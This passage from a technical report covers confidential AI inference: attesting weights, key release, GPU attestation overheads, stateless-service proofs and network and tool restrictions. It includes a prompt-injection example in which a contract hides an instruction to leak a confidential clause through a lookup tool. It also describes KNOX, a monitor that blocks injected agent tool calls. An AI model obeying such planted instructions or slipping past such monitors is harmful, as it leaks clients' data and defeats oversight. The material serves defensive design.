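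Tinfoil reports build times of 5 seconds for a 549 MB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554 GB model. The build is needed only once per model version. Verification also slows loading. On a fast drive, with none of the files already in memory, reading a model takes about 80% longer, so a one-minute load would take about 1 minute 48 seconds. Tinfoil expects changes in Linux kernel 6.19 to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed.

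The root hash establishes which bytes the engine can read from that disk, but the measured configuration must also make the engine use only that disk.

### Baked-in weights, signed files and hashing at load

An operator could avoid the separate disk by building the weights into the virtual machine's image. Tinfoil decided against this because every model would then need its own image, even though the images would be mostly identical. With a separate disk, reviewers can examine one image and the operator can use it for many models, changing only the root hash.

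Developers can also sign their model files. Sigstore's Model Transparency tool lets anyone who downloads a model check who signed it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a much broader scheme in which signatures connect training data, weights, quantised versions and individual outputs. It is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and expires on 2 October 2026. Tinfoil objects that signatures are checked only once, after the download, and a malicious hypervisor can alter the disk later. A signature is more useful earlier, when it can show that the files the operator packed came from the model's developer.

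A third option is for the measured server to hash the weights as it loads them. Imamura describes this for an open-source server that runs secret weights. The server puts the resulting digest in REPORT_DATA, a runtime register or an IMA log. The verifier can trust the digest because it has already checked the code that computed it. This suits an operator who doesn't know at launch which model a machine will run. However, it adds the hashing code to the trusted computing base, and that code has to run at the right moment.

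Hashing 140 GB of weights for every request would be too slow, so the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes them at start-up and reuses that digest in each later attestation. Later reports therefore depend on the measured code not having changed the weights since start-up. An engine that accepts new adapters while it runs would break that assumption.

These methods need a TEE large enough to hold the model. Secure memory on phones and similar devices may be only 10–32 MB, so *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) instead checks for watermarks in the outputs of a few of the model's layers.

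### When a correct hash accompanies the wrong model

Suppose the contract summariser used hashing at load. The server opens the weights file, computes a hash that matches the expected one and closes the file. It then gives the file's path to the inference engine, which opens the file again. The host controls the disk, so it can supply the approved weights for the first read and different ones for the second. The attestation report would then contain the approved model's hash even though a different model was summarising the contracts.

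The system in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* closes this gap by opening each file only once. Its loader hashes the base weights, tokenizer, configuration files and adapter, keeps the hashed bytes in protected memory, and passes those same bytes to the engine. dm-verity instead allows a second read but checks it as strictly as the first.

The same project shows that an engine can load an adapter without using it. An adapter adds a correction to the base weights, multiplied by a scale λ. The adapters in the experiments had a scale of 2, but if a setting changes λ to 0, the adapter still loads with the correct hash and has no effect. In tests with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, outputs at λ = 0 matched the outputs with the adapter switched off, token for token. The loader therefore checks the adapter's scale and dimensions before attaching it.

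Quantisation can cause a similar mismatch. If the server hashes 16-bit files and the engine then converts them to 4 bits, the hash doesn't cover the weights the engine computes with. The operator can measure the quantisation flag, or quantise the model in advance and hash the result. If the model is quantised in advance, customers will want evidence that the smaller files came from the model they know. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a TEE that takes the original weights, quantises them, hashes both versions and signs a statement linking the two hashes.

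The order in which the data is hashed also matters. Suppose a scheme hashes each weight matrix separately, sorts the hashes and then hashes the sorted list. Swapping two matrices of the same shape between layers produces a different, probably useless model, but the final hash stays the same because the sorted list does. A scheme that hashes files in the order the disk lists them has the opposite fault, because two machines with identical models may report different hashes. Modelwrap avoids both problems because its root hash covers the whole disk image, including file names and positions, and the standard directory structure makes the image come out the same each time.

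### Releasing a key only to attested software

Owners of secret weights also worry that whoever runs the machine will copy them. They can encrypt the weights and give the decryption key only to a machine that proves, through attestation, that it is running approved software. The contract summariser's weights are public, but its operator would need something like this if it switched to a private model and ran it on a law firm's own servers.

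In a reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner can store the encrypted weights anywhere and keeps the decryption key in a key-management service. The TEE sends the service an attestation report tied to a temporary public key, much as it would for a customer's connection. If the report satisfies the owner's policy, the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back.

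The location of the key service affects who can steal the weights:

- **With the cloud provider.** This is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights without attesting anything.
- **On the owner's own machine.** A stolen cloud account is then no longer enough. The owner has to secure a connection over an outside network and write code that validates attestation reports correctly, which is easy to get wrong.
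- **Inside the TEE.** The key never leaves protected memory. Some TEEs, however, have no permanent storage in which to keep it across restarts.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's security guidelines effectively require the last arrangement for models dangerous enough to attract the most capable state attackers. They also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models, except when a machine needs to load the weights.

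The policy has to identify the right program, and a launch measurement may be too coarse for that. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a Kubernetes system in which one confidential virtual machine runs many containers. Every group of containers on the machine has the same launch measurement, so any group could request another's key. The company had to give each workload its own identity. A program with a different image or different arguments now receives the encrypted disk but not the key.

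A strict policy can also stop a legitimate service. During the Intel TDX project, an automatic update changed three entries in the virtual machine's boot menu. The processor's firmware was up to date, but the verifier rejected the boot log and withheld the adapter's key. The owner of a private model therefore has to update the policy alongside the software, or accept that the service may not restart.

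Encrypted weights still need a root hash. Tinfoil suggests dm-crypt, Linux's disk encryption, for private weights. In its usual form, dm-crypt hides data without detecting changes to it, so the machine needs dm-verity to reject altered blocks.

Key release gives customers little evidence of their own, because the owner still has the key and can run the same weights on an unattested machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which describes such a design, lists several dangers it does not address, including a malicious image from the model's provider, an application that logs prompts, and a compromised administrator of the key service. A law firm that sends contracts to such a system needs to check the image for itself first.

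### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard for key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. A manifest states the conditions under which a machine may decrypt a model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a workload gets the decryption key. The workload first asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. It then sends evidence from the CPU, and from the GPU where the policy requires it, that ties together the challenge, the workload's measurement and a key for encrypting the reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weights' key so that only that workload can read it.

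OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Its public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because the broker and the workload both run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite's 91 tests all pass, but they use synthetic root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Pogorelec concludes that passing the suite confirms the program's logic, and that a builder must test the actual hardware separately. The standard does not protect against an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key, since a report signed with a stolen key looks genuine.

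The owner may want to withdraw permission later. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says the release decision must survive software updates and expired authorisations. Refusing the key stops a machine from decrypting the weights the next time it starts, but a machine that has already decrypted them can keep using them. To prevent this, the measured software would have to check its permission regularly and erase the weights when permission lapses.

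### Following the weights onto the GPU

So far the weights are only in the confidential virtual machine's memory. A service could keep them there and run the model entirely on the CPU, which would leave the customer with one report to check, but the model would run much more slowly. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* measured 1.98 tokens (word fragments) per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on the protected CPU and 72.45, about 37 times as many, on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode. A 140 GB model therefore needs GPUs.

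NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU. According to *C8s* (2026), which describes Confidential AI's version of Kubernetes, the mode requires a CPU that supports confidential computing, and trust in the whole machine depends on that CPU. The driver inside the virtual machine encrypts the weights and places the ciphertext in memory that the host can see. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. The GPU also blocks the host from accessing GPU memory and disables profiling tools that could leak what it is computing.

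*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how the GPU signs a report of its own. When each GPU starts, it derives a signing key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. A chain of certificates connects that key to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute another. It then compares the reported measurements with the values expected for that version of the firmware and driver. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into its READY state.

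None of these measurements covers the model, so the evidence for the weights still comes from the CPU side. The measured kernel checked the weights as it read them from disk, and the measured engine then sent them over an encrypted link to a GPU that had passed its check.

A verifier needs to know that the GPU report comes from the GPU used by the virtual machine in the CPU report. Otherwise, an operator could pair a report from an approved virtual machine with one from a genuine GPU in another building, while the virtual machine used an unprotected GPU. Auditors have found deployed services that did not link the two reports. Putting the verifier's random number in both reports shows that they are recent, but it doesn't link them, because the operator can forward the number to any GPU.

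The virtual machine's measured software can make the connection. It asks for a report from the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted link, checks that report and then fills in the CPU report's free field as

REPORT_DATA = H(n ‖ K ‖ H(G))

where n is the verifier's random number, K is the public key that customers connect to, and G is the GPU's report. SHA-512 produces exactly the 64 bytes that the field holds. The CPU's signature now covers all three values. The link still depends on the measured code accepting G only from the GPU that it is using, so reviewers need to read that part of the code. With several GPUs, the hash has to include a report from each.

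### What confidential mode costs

Published figures for the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single H100 at Google Cloud. Throughput was 15.0% and 17.5% lower than in ordinary operation. They report the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential figure. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used the newer B200 and found that the slowdown depended mostly on the serving software.

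| Set-up | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, unmodified serving software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched software, most workloads | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, patched, 2,048-token answers | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
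| Eight B200s, patched, 2,048-token answers | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched, 256-token answers | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |

The slowdown on a single B200 comes mainly from communication between the CPU and the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Recording a whole step as a single command removes nearly all of this delay. In a synthetic test, it reduced the confidential version's running time from 2.41 times that of the normal version to 1.04 times. Confidential mode also makes the CPU wait while it copies each new token back from the GPU, but software patches move the copying into the background.

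Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential inference and so benefits from low overhead figures, but their method is sound. They compared runs on the same machine with the same disks, changing only the confidential settings, and they published the poor results of unmodified software beside the good ones. The H100 study did not investigate the cause of its slowdown, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the older chip. On the H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that overhead was high for small inputs and batches and fell as they grew.

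An operator planning capacity should test its own workload. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity on a single H100. They found that the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in ordinary mode, so a test under light load would have missed part of the overhead.

### Several GPUs, several machines and other chips

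Models too large for one GPU raise further problems. The confidential H100 machines that Wang and colleagues rented from Google Cloud have one GPU each, with 80 GB of memory, so the contract summariser's weights would not fit. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so it could hold the weights and leave about 43 GB for the contracts being processed.

When a model needs several B200s, confidential mode encrypts the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced the link's bandwidth by 10–18%. The effect on a service depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, so the GPUs must constantly exchange results. With 32,000-token inputs and 256-token answers, similar to contract summaries, a four-GPU set-up using some tensor parallelism lost 14.5% of its throughput. A different model on eight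 GPUs, without tensor parallelism in the attention layers, lost 1.9%. The contract summariser can avoid this loss by staying on one B200. Its main slowdown would then be at start-up, since Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second, against 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those rates, copying 140 GB takes 40 seconds instead of 3.

The problem is worse when a service runs across several machines. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which large clusters normally use to let a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Data instead has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU and then to the other GPU, with slow encrypted copying at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on a running service. They expect TDISP, a standard for bringing devices such as GPUs and network cards directly inside the protected area,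 to help, but the necessary hardware and driver support had not shipped for their system by mid-2026. A customer of a multi-machine service also needs evidence for every machine that handles the prompt and for the connections between them.

Attestation on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips depends mainly on whether the accelerator can sign a report that an outsider can check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give NVIDIA's H100 as their example of a chip with built-in support. For accelerators without it, they describe attaching the chip to the CPU's TEE and relying on the CPU or the hypervisor to keep other programs away. They warn that this is "not airtight", partly because data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator. A customer who receives only a CPU report from a service on TPUs or Trainium should assume that they are trusting the cloud company to protect the weights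 and prompts on the accelerator.

### What the hash of secret weights shows

Customers can recompute the root hash of the contract summariser's model because its weights are public. If the operator replaced it with a private model, customers would still see a root hash in the evidence, but they couldn't recompute it without the weights.

The hash would still be useful for comparisons. A law firm that finds the same value in March and in June knows that the weights have not changed, which rules out an unannounced switch to a cheaper model. Two firms can compare their values to confirm that neither is getting an inferior version. If the value changes in July, the firms know that something on the disk is different, but they can't tell whether a file was renamed or the model was replaced.

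Customers cannot tell from the hash what the weights contain. The hash would stay constant even if the operator advertised a large model but served a small one from the first day, or if someone had trained the model to leave certain clauses out of its summaries. To learn more, customers need someone to test the weights and link the results to that hash.

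## Proving that the service keeps no memory between requests

The contract summariser's operator claims that the service keeps no memory between requests. That covers two promises. The promise about retention is that once a law firm has its summary, no copy of the contract remains for anyone to read. The promise about influence is that one firm's contract can't affect the summary of another's. Influence has a simple mathematical form. Let x be the current request, y a possible summary, and h and h′ any two histories of earlier requests. The service is free of influence if, for every choice of these,

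P(y | x, h) = P(y | x, h′)

A service can prevent past requests from influencing later answers and still retain their contents, or the reverse. If it copies every contract into a log that the model never reads, the equation holds but the operator has the contracts. If it stores only the average risk of past contracts and grades new ones against that, it retains no contract text but the equation fails. A tester can check for influence by sending the same request after different histories, but this test can't detect retention.

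Protected hardware guarantees neither promise, because a TEE can protect a service that stores old conversations just as well as one that stores none. For example, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory layer for Google's private cloud service, which runs on attested hardware.

### Where a contract can survive

Because "no memory" is a claim that something is absent, a reviewer has to confirm from the measured code and settings that each of the following safeguards is active.

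| Where data can survive | Measure that removes it | What the measurements must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Files and databases on the machine | Read-only disks, and no writable disk | The boot program and its list of permitted disks |
| Temporary files | A file system held in memory, emptied after each request | The mount settings and the code that empties it |
| Swap space (memory that the kernel moves to disk when it runs short) | No swap | The boot program and its settings |
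| Logs | A short list of permitted fields, none containing request text | Logging flags, and every program that handles a contract |
| Crash dumps (copies of a program's memory, saved when it fails) | Dumps switched off for programs and for the kernel | The boot program and the kernel command line |
| Key-value cache (a model's intermediate results) | No reuse between requests, and overwriting after each one | The engine's flags and its cache code |
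| Other GPU memory | Overwriting, and regular restarts of the engine | The engine and the program that restarts it |
| Weights and adapters | Read-only weights, no training code, no adapter loading | The weights' root hash, the engine and its flags |
| Copies made by an administrator | No remote shell or debugger | The whole image, and the report's POLICY field |

A service that needs more temporary space than fits in memory can use a writable disk if measured code generates a random encryption key at start-up and keeps it only in protected memory. The host can copy the encrypted disk at any time, so deleting the data depends on losing the key, which happens when the virtual machine stops. Until then, software inside the machine can still read everything on the disk.

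The key-value cache is the largest piece of data left over from a request. For every token it reads, a model computes "key" and "value" numbers in each layer, and the engine keeps them to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Suppose the summariser's model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes each. One token then takes 80 × 2,048 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, and a 30,000-token contract leaves about 9.8 GB in GPU memory. The cached numbers are as sensitive as the text. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source confidential inference system, cites earlier work that reconstructed users' prompts from them. Its own design wipes the cache and the decrypted prompt before the response leaves the machine.

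Engines often keep the cache so that a later request beginning with the same text can skip some of the work. The cache salt described earlier stops one customer's request from reusing another's entries. This prevents those entries from influencing the request, but they stay in memory until something overwrites them.

Restarting the engine's process is a cruder remedy, but it also clears leftover state that nobody anticipated. It is too slow after every contract, since copying 140 GB of weights to a confidential GPU takes about 40 seconds. Restarting once an hour would take about 1.1% of the service's time. The hardware's report does not show how long the engine has been running, so the restart rule has to be in measured code. Triggering the restart by a count of requests is safer than using a clock, which the host may be able to influence.

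Changed weights are a less obvious kind of memory. In *PCC* (2024), a commentary on Apple's design, the security firm Trail of Bits accepts that a no-retention claim may be true of a system that only runs a model. It argues that a system that also trains on user data keeps some of that data. An unchanged root hash shows that the weights file on disk hasn't been updated by training on anyone's contracts. The engine could still alter its working copy in GPU memory, so reviewers have to confirm that the engine runs no training code and accepts no new adapters.

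### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known production system built around this claim is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists "stateless computation" as the first of five requirements. Under this requirement, the system may use personal data only to fulfil the user's request. Nobody but the user may see the data, not even Apple's staff, and the system may not retain it after returning the response, "including via logging or for debugging".

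Apple uses several overlapping measures, on the assumption that its own code may contain mistakes:

- The inference process deletes a request's data when the request is complete.
- The system periodically recycles the address spaces (the regions of memory assigned to programs) that handle user data, in case something stayed behind.
- The server's security processor picks new random encryption keys for the data volume at every reboot and never stores them, so a reboot makes anything written there unreadable.
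- The servers have no remote shell, no interactive debugger and no general-purpose logging. Only predefined, audited logs and metrics can leave.
- Only code on a list that Apple has signed can run, and nobody can extend the list while the server is running.

Apple publishes the measurements of all Private Cloud Compute software in a transparency log, and a user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish each release's binaries within 90 days of the log entry. A release that accidentally logged prompts could therefore serve users for weeks before outsiders could inspect the binaries and find the fault.

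Researchers can run the published software in a virtual machine that Apple supplies, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* invites them to report flaws for a reward. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the system from the user's side and found that its replies did not depend on earlier requests, as Apple promises. They are more guarded about whether the server retains requests, because no cryptographic protocol can force it to forget what it has read. Deletion therefore depends on software, and outsiders can't rebuild Apple's binaries from source to check them.

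Dittmar and colleagues also looked at whether a server could recognise a returning user, which it would need to do to keep a personal memory. PCC hides users' network addresses behind a relay run by another company and authorises requests with anonymous tokens. The researchers found an extra value in those tokens that could link requests from the same device. Apple limits the risk by giving all the necessary parts only to the server that processes the request, but that server also reads the prompt. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that a flaw in the code that sets up PCC servers undermined the system's privacy guarantees.

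Much of the design works without Apple's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* applies the same five requirements to servers at Google Cloud with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. The system replaces shared inference software after it has run for a short time, and a separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys. The contract summariser could use both measures.

An operator that calls its service "stateless" should also say whether the claim applies to a request, a connection or a user's whole history. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a new contents list for Apple's PCC security guide. The list includes both "Stateless Inference" and a "Multi-Turn Agent", which works over a lasting connection "with bounded cross-request state". Such an agent may well discard everything when the connection closes, but until then it keeps some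 information from one request to the next.

### Approved code that keeps the prompt

A service can log a customer's prompt even if every signature and hash the customer checks is correct. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that an approved program could return the correct response while also writing the prompt to a log on the untrusted host, and the attestation report would still be valid.

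Such logging need not be malicious. An engineer may add a line that logs any request that causes an error. If unusual characters cause the errors, only contracts containing them end up in the log. An auditor can search for this by running the released image, sending a contract that contains a unique string, crashing the engine and looking for the string in every file and output. The test will miss code that compresses or encrypts the text before writing it out, or that acts only on inputs the auditor didn't try.

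The operator can also have the kernel block writes, whatever the engine attempts. *Landlock*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes one mechanism that restricts a group of processes' general rights to use the file system or the network. Measured code has to apply the restriction before the engine starts. Reviewers can then examine a short list of rules instead of the whole engine, as with the firewall.

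### Confine: proving what the software does

Formal verification goes further than testing because a mathematical proof about a program covers every possible run, within the proof's assumptions. Daniel Kang's research group applied it to "zero data retention", a promise many AI providers make to business customers. In November 2026, it emerged that several providers had kept data despite such promises. The group's audit of six attested services had also found that a passing check often did not establish what the service computed. The group's project, Confine, consists of two systems.

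Verity is an inference service that the group designed for verification. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Kang reports a proof that successful responses depend only on the current request and the approved model, and return through the encrypted channel of the client who made the request. The first part is close to the equation for influence. It is stronger than memory safety, the usual goal for secure code, which ensures that a program accesses only memory it is allowed to use. In Kang's example, a reusable engine handles Alice's medical record, then reads a leftover cache entry while answering Bob. Alice's record affects Bob's answer even though every memory access may be valid. Verity's proofs also cover the controls on how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

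For Bastion, the group and Intrinsic Technologies used llama2.c, a compact C program that runs Llama 2 models, without changing its source. They proved that the compiled program cannot create, modify or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program on the same machine. If the operator starts the program afresh for each request, that pipe is the only way it can pass information to its next run.

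Bastion's proof is about the compiled program, which suits attestation well because the hardware measures binaries. The customer can compare the attested hash with the hash of the exact file that the proof describes, so a compiler bug can't introduce a difference between the attested program and the proven one. Other groups are also verifying compiled programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof, produced with the help of frontier AI models, that covers a Linux process running an entire compiled program.

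Bastion's result also holds for any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout. The program couldn't write to a file even if the operator kept the weights secret or a saboteur altered them. But because the proof covers any such weights, it doesn't show which model is answering, and the customer needs the root hash for that.

Both results depend on conditions outside the program:

- The proof's mathematical model of the machine has to match the real one wherever the property depends on it.
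- The TEE has to work, since an operator who can read its memory has no need of a log.
- The customer's software has to refuse any program other than the verified one.
- In Bastion's case, the program at the other end of the pipe has to be trustworthy too. It receives the output and could store it.

Neither system is close to the scale of a commercial service. At two bytes per parameter, the contract summariser's 140 GB of weights hold about 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Llama-2-7B and more than a hundred times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

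Model size may be a smaller obstacle than the inference engine, because Bastion's proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights. llama2.c handles one sequence of text at a time on the CPU, whereas vLLM handles many customers' requests together, moves cache blocks between them and works through a GPU driver. Each of these can leave data behind.

Running the summariser on Bastion itself would mean giving up much of the service. Llama 2 models accept at most 4,096 tokens, so a 30,000-token contract would not fit. The Intel TDX project described earlier got 1.98 tokens per second from a model of similar size on a protected CPU. At that speed, a 500-token summary would take over four minutes.

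### A design for the contract summariser

The operator can still borrow Bastion's structure by running vLLM in a process that may write only to a pipe leading to the measured gateway. The kernel enforces this limit, so the customer relies on the kernel, whereas Bastion's users rely on a proof. The GPU weakens the restriction because vLLM also has to exchange data with the GPU's driver, and that traffic needs its own review.

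The service's measured configuration file then gains these lines:

```
disks:            system (read-only), weights (read-only)
scratch:          memory only
swap:             off
crash_dumps:      off
request_logging:  off
metrics:          request_count, latency, error_code
cache_reuse:      off
cache_wipe:       after each request
adapter_loading:  off
engine_restart:   every 500 requests
remote_shell:     none
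```

Turning off cache reuse adds little work here. With a 500-token system prompt and a 30,000-token contract, reuse could have saved under 2% of the input processing. Wiping the cache may require a change to vLLM, and reviewers would then have to study the modified copy. An operator who wants to keep the public release could rely on restarts alone, but should then say that traces of a contract may stay in protected memory for up to 500 requests.

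The evidence for these lines differs in strength. A reviewer can confirm that the machine mounts no writable disk by reading a short boot program. To confirm that the engine wipes every copy of a contract, the reviewer must follow the text through vLLM and the GPU libraries, and can easily miss a copy. The gateway handles both the contract and the summary in plain text, and it is small enough to read line by line. It would also be the most practical part of the service to verify formally.

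### Memory outside the protected machine

A service that keeps no memory between requests can still take part in a long conversation, because chat applications commonly store the transcript themselves and send all of it with each new message. The contract summariser's gateway accepts only a contract, but a user can paste last month's summary into the document. A program that saves the model's outputs and sends them back later gives the model a memory without changing the server's attestation report. This matters most when the no-memory claim is meant to stop an AI system from pursuing a plan over many sessions.

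The operator can also keep any data that passes outside the TEE. If the encrypted connection ends at a load balancer in front of the confidential virtual machine, the operator can record every contract there. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of requests during troubleshooting. If the connection ends inside the TEE, the operator still sees who connected, when, and roughly how long the contract was, and its billing system may need some of this information.

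The operator can store encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it later. In *OpenPcc*, each server creates one key pair at start-up and uses it until it shuts down. Anyone who later obtained the private key could decrypt every recorded request encrypted to that server during that time. Restarting servers often, with a new key pair each time, therefore limits how many requests one stolen key would expose.

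## Proving which tools and network connections are available

The contract summariser's operator also claims that the model has no tools and that the service opens no outbound connections. This is the easiest case to prove, because the service only has to receive a contract and return a summary. If the measured image contains no program that turns the model's text into actions, and lets nothing out of the machine except the reply, a reviewer can confirm both claims by reading the gateway, the boot program and a few firewall rules.

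### A model that only returns text

vLLM's standard chat interface can recognise a model's request for a tool and pass it on in a structured form, but the caller has to run the tool. The `--enable-auto-tool-choice` flag, which lets a model choose tools for itself, is off by default according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. A verifier can confirm that the measured launch flags leave it out. If they include `--config`, which makes vLLM read more options from a file, a reviewer also has to check that the measurements cover that file.

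Even with the setting off, a caller can use its own tools to act on the model's text. A law firm's program could search each summary for a deadline and email the client. Coding assistants routinely work this way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes how the model runs on a provider's server while shell commands and package installations run on the developer's machine, with the developer's authority. The server's attestation report is the same whether the caller prints the model's text or executes it. The gateway accepts only a contract, but a caller can describe tools in the contract's text. The operator should therefore claim only that the service runs no tools, not that the model cannot affect the outside world.

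### Why the network rules belong inside the TEE

Operators usually restrict a program's network access from outside the program. For agents on Kubernetes, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends blocking all traffic by default and allowing only name lookups, an agent gateway and a short list of hosts. This protects the operator from a misbehaving agent, but it gives a customer no evidence about the operator. The operator's own cluster enforces the rules, and the operator can change them in a minute without changing any field in the attestation report. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs agents in small virtual machines and signs a record of every decision about an outgoing connection, but it also requires trust in the host, which runs both the network proxy and the signing program.

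An honest operator can also be wrong about its network. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs sandboxes for training agents. Six of its pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together) were labelled as having no outgoing access, but a live check found that all six reached the internet, because only a patched version of one component installed the block. In another check, sandboxes with blocked outgoing traffic still ran commands from an unrelated pod, because incoming connections required no authentication. Sandman now uses separate start-up containers to install network rules that the main container cannot change.

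The contract summariser can apply the same division of powers inside the TEE:

1. The measured boot program loads the firewall rules before any other program can use the network.
2. The rules accept connections to the gateway's port and let replies to those connections leave. They drop everything else, including name lookups, because a program can hide data in the name it asks for.
3. The boot program starts vLLM without a network interface of its own and without the privilege to add one, so vLLM can reach only the gateway.

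The host still supplies the virtual network card and carries every packet. It can delay, drop or copy packets, but it can't make the measured kernel send one that the rules forbid. Reviewers can read the rules and also test them by starting the published image and trying to connect to an outside machine from vLLM's process.

These rules are needed even on hardware that gives programs no direct network access. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* states that an enclave has no external networking, only a local socket to its parent, the ordinary virtual machine that launched it. But a program on the parent can relay data between that socket and the internet, and AWS supplies one so that enclaves can call its key-management service. One of the agents described below chats on Telegram from inside a Nitro enclave. A "no outbound connections" claim on Nitro therefore also depends on measured code that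 uses the socket only to answer requests.

Data can still leak through the model's replies. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* finds that when several parties give a model private data, its answers can reveal one party's data to another, even though the model runs in a TEE. This risk is lower for the contract summariser, because each request contains one firm's contract and the service keeps nothing between requests. A service that answered questions across several firms' documents would also need to check its outputs.

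### Adding one tool

Suppose the operator now wants the summariser to look up the parties to a contract in a public company register. The claims become "one tool" and "connections only to the register", and the configuration file changes:

```
outbound:       company register only
tools:          company_lookup
lookup_input:   8 digits
lookup_limit:   10 per contract
```

The last two lines are there because data can also leak through a permitted destination. The other side's lawyers could hide an instruction in the contract telling the model to search the register for the text of a confidential clause. Planting instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. If the lookup tool accepted free text, the register would receive the clause. An eight-digit company number has only 10^8 possible values, so the digits of one lookup can carry at most log₂(10^8) ≈ 26.6 bits,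 or a little over three bytes, and those of ten lookups about 33 bytes.

Fixed rules like these work well when a service has one tool with a simple input. An agent that chooses among hundreds of tools needs different permissions for different tasks.

### KNOX and the EU's regulatory sandboxes

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system for regulators to observe an agent without seeing its weights. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for testing AI systems before release. The authority in charge must provide "written proof of the activities carried out in the sandbox" and an exit report. Article 78 protects trade secrets, including source code. The Act doesn't say how to build a sandbox. The researchers interpret these articles as requiring tamper-resistant evidence that several regulators can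 check independently.

KNOX handles a task in five steps:

1. A planner model reads the user's prompt, before it or any other model has seen outside material, and writes an ordered list of the tool calls that the task needs.
2. KNOX turns the list into an attested policy manifest. The manifest also contains the permitted system calls (requests to the kernel, such as opening a file), the regulations that apply and the conditions for stopping.
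3. An executor model carries out the task and proposes one tool call at a time. Only the executor reads web pages, emails and other material that could contain planted instructions.
4. An attested reference monitor compares each proposed call with the manifest and either allows or blocks it.
5. The monitor adds the call and its decision to an attested execution graph.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a spreadsheet and email the summary to an auditor. The manifest lists a terminal command on that file, followed by an email to the auditor's address. If the spreadsheet contains a planted instruction to send the summary to someone else, the executor may propose an email with the wrong recipient. That call's hash differs from the planned call's hash, so the monitor blocks the email and records the attempt.

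The graph uses the extend rule again, this time in software. If m_i is the hash of entry i and seq_i its position, then

c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)

The final value changes if anyone removes, reorders or edits an entry. A second hash covers the graph's branches, which matter when several agents share a task. Anyone could compute matching hashes for an invented run, so KNOX puts both values into a report that the hardware signs. This protects the record of a single run, but a developer could still perform many runs and submit only the most favorable ones. A regulator should therefore choose the prompts itself or have measured code count the runs.

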